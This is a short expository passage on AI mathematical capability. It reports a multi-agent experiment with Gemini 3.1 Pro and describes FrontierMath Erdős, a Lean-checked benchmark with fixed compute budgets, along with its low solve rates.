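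*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gives some idea of how much extra compute at answer time can achieve. The researchers ran many cooperating agents, without internet access, on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released three months before OpenAI's announcement. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system wrote a 22-page draft built around the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The researchers already knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem, and they describe the draft as pursuing the new bound, which is a weaker claim than proving it. Still, an older public model might have come close to the solution in February if someone had used it this way.

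*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that companies often announce mathematical results proved by their models without saying how many problems they tried or how much compute they used. As a result, nobody knows when models first became able to prove such results. The benchmark fixes both conditions by giving every model the same 68 tasks and up to $300 of compute for each. The tasks are based on open Erdős problems that Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check, so it can fail even with a correct argument. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the tasks, or about two, and the other four models solved none. A forecaster predicting the next such milestone therefore has one score above zero to work from, about as much data as there was for MMLU at the end of 2020.
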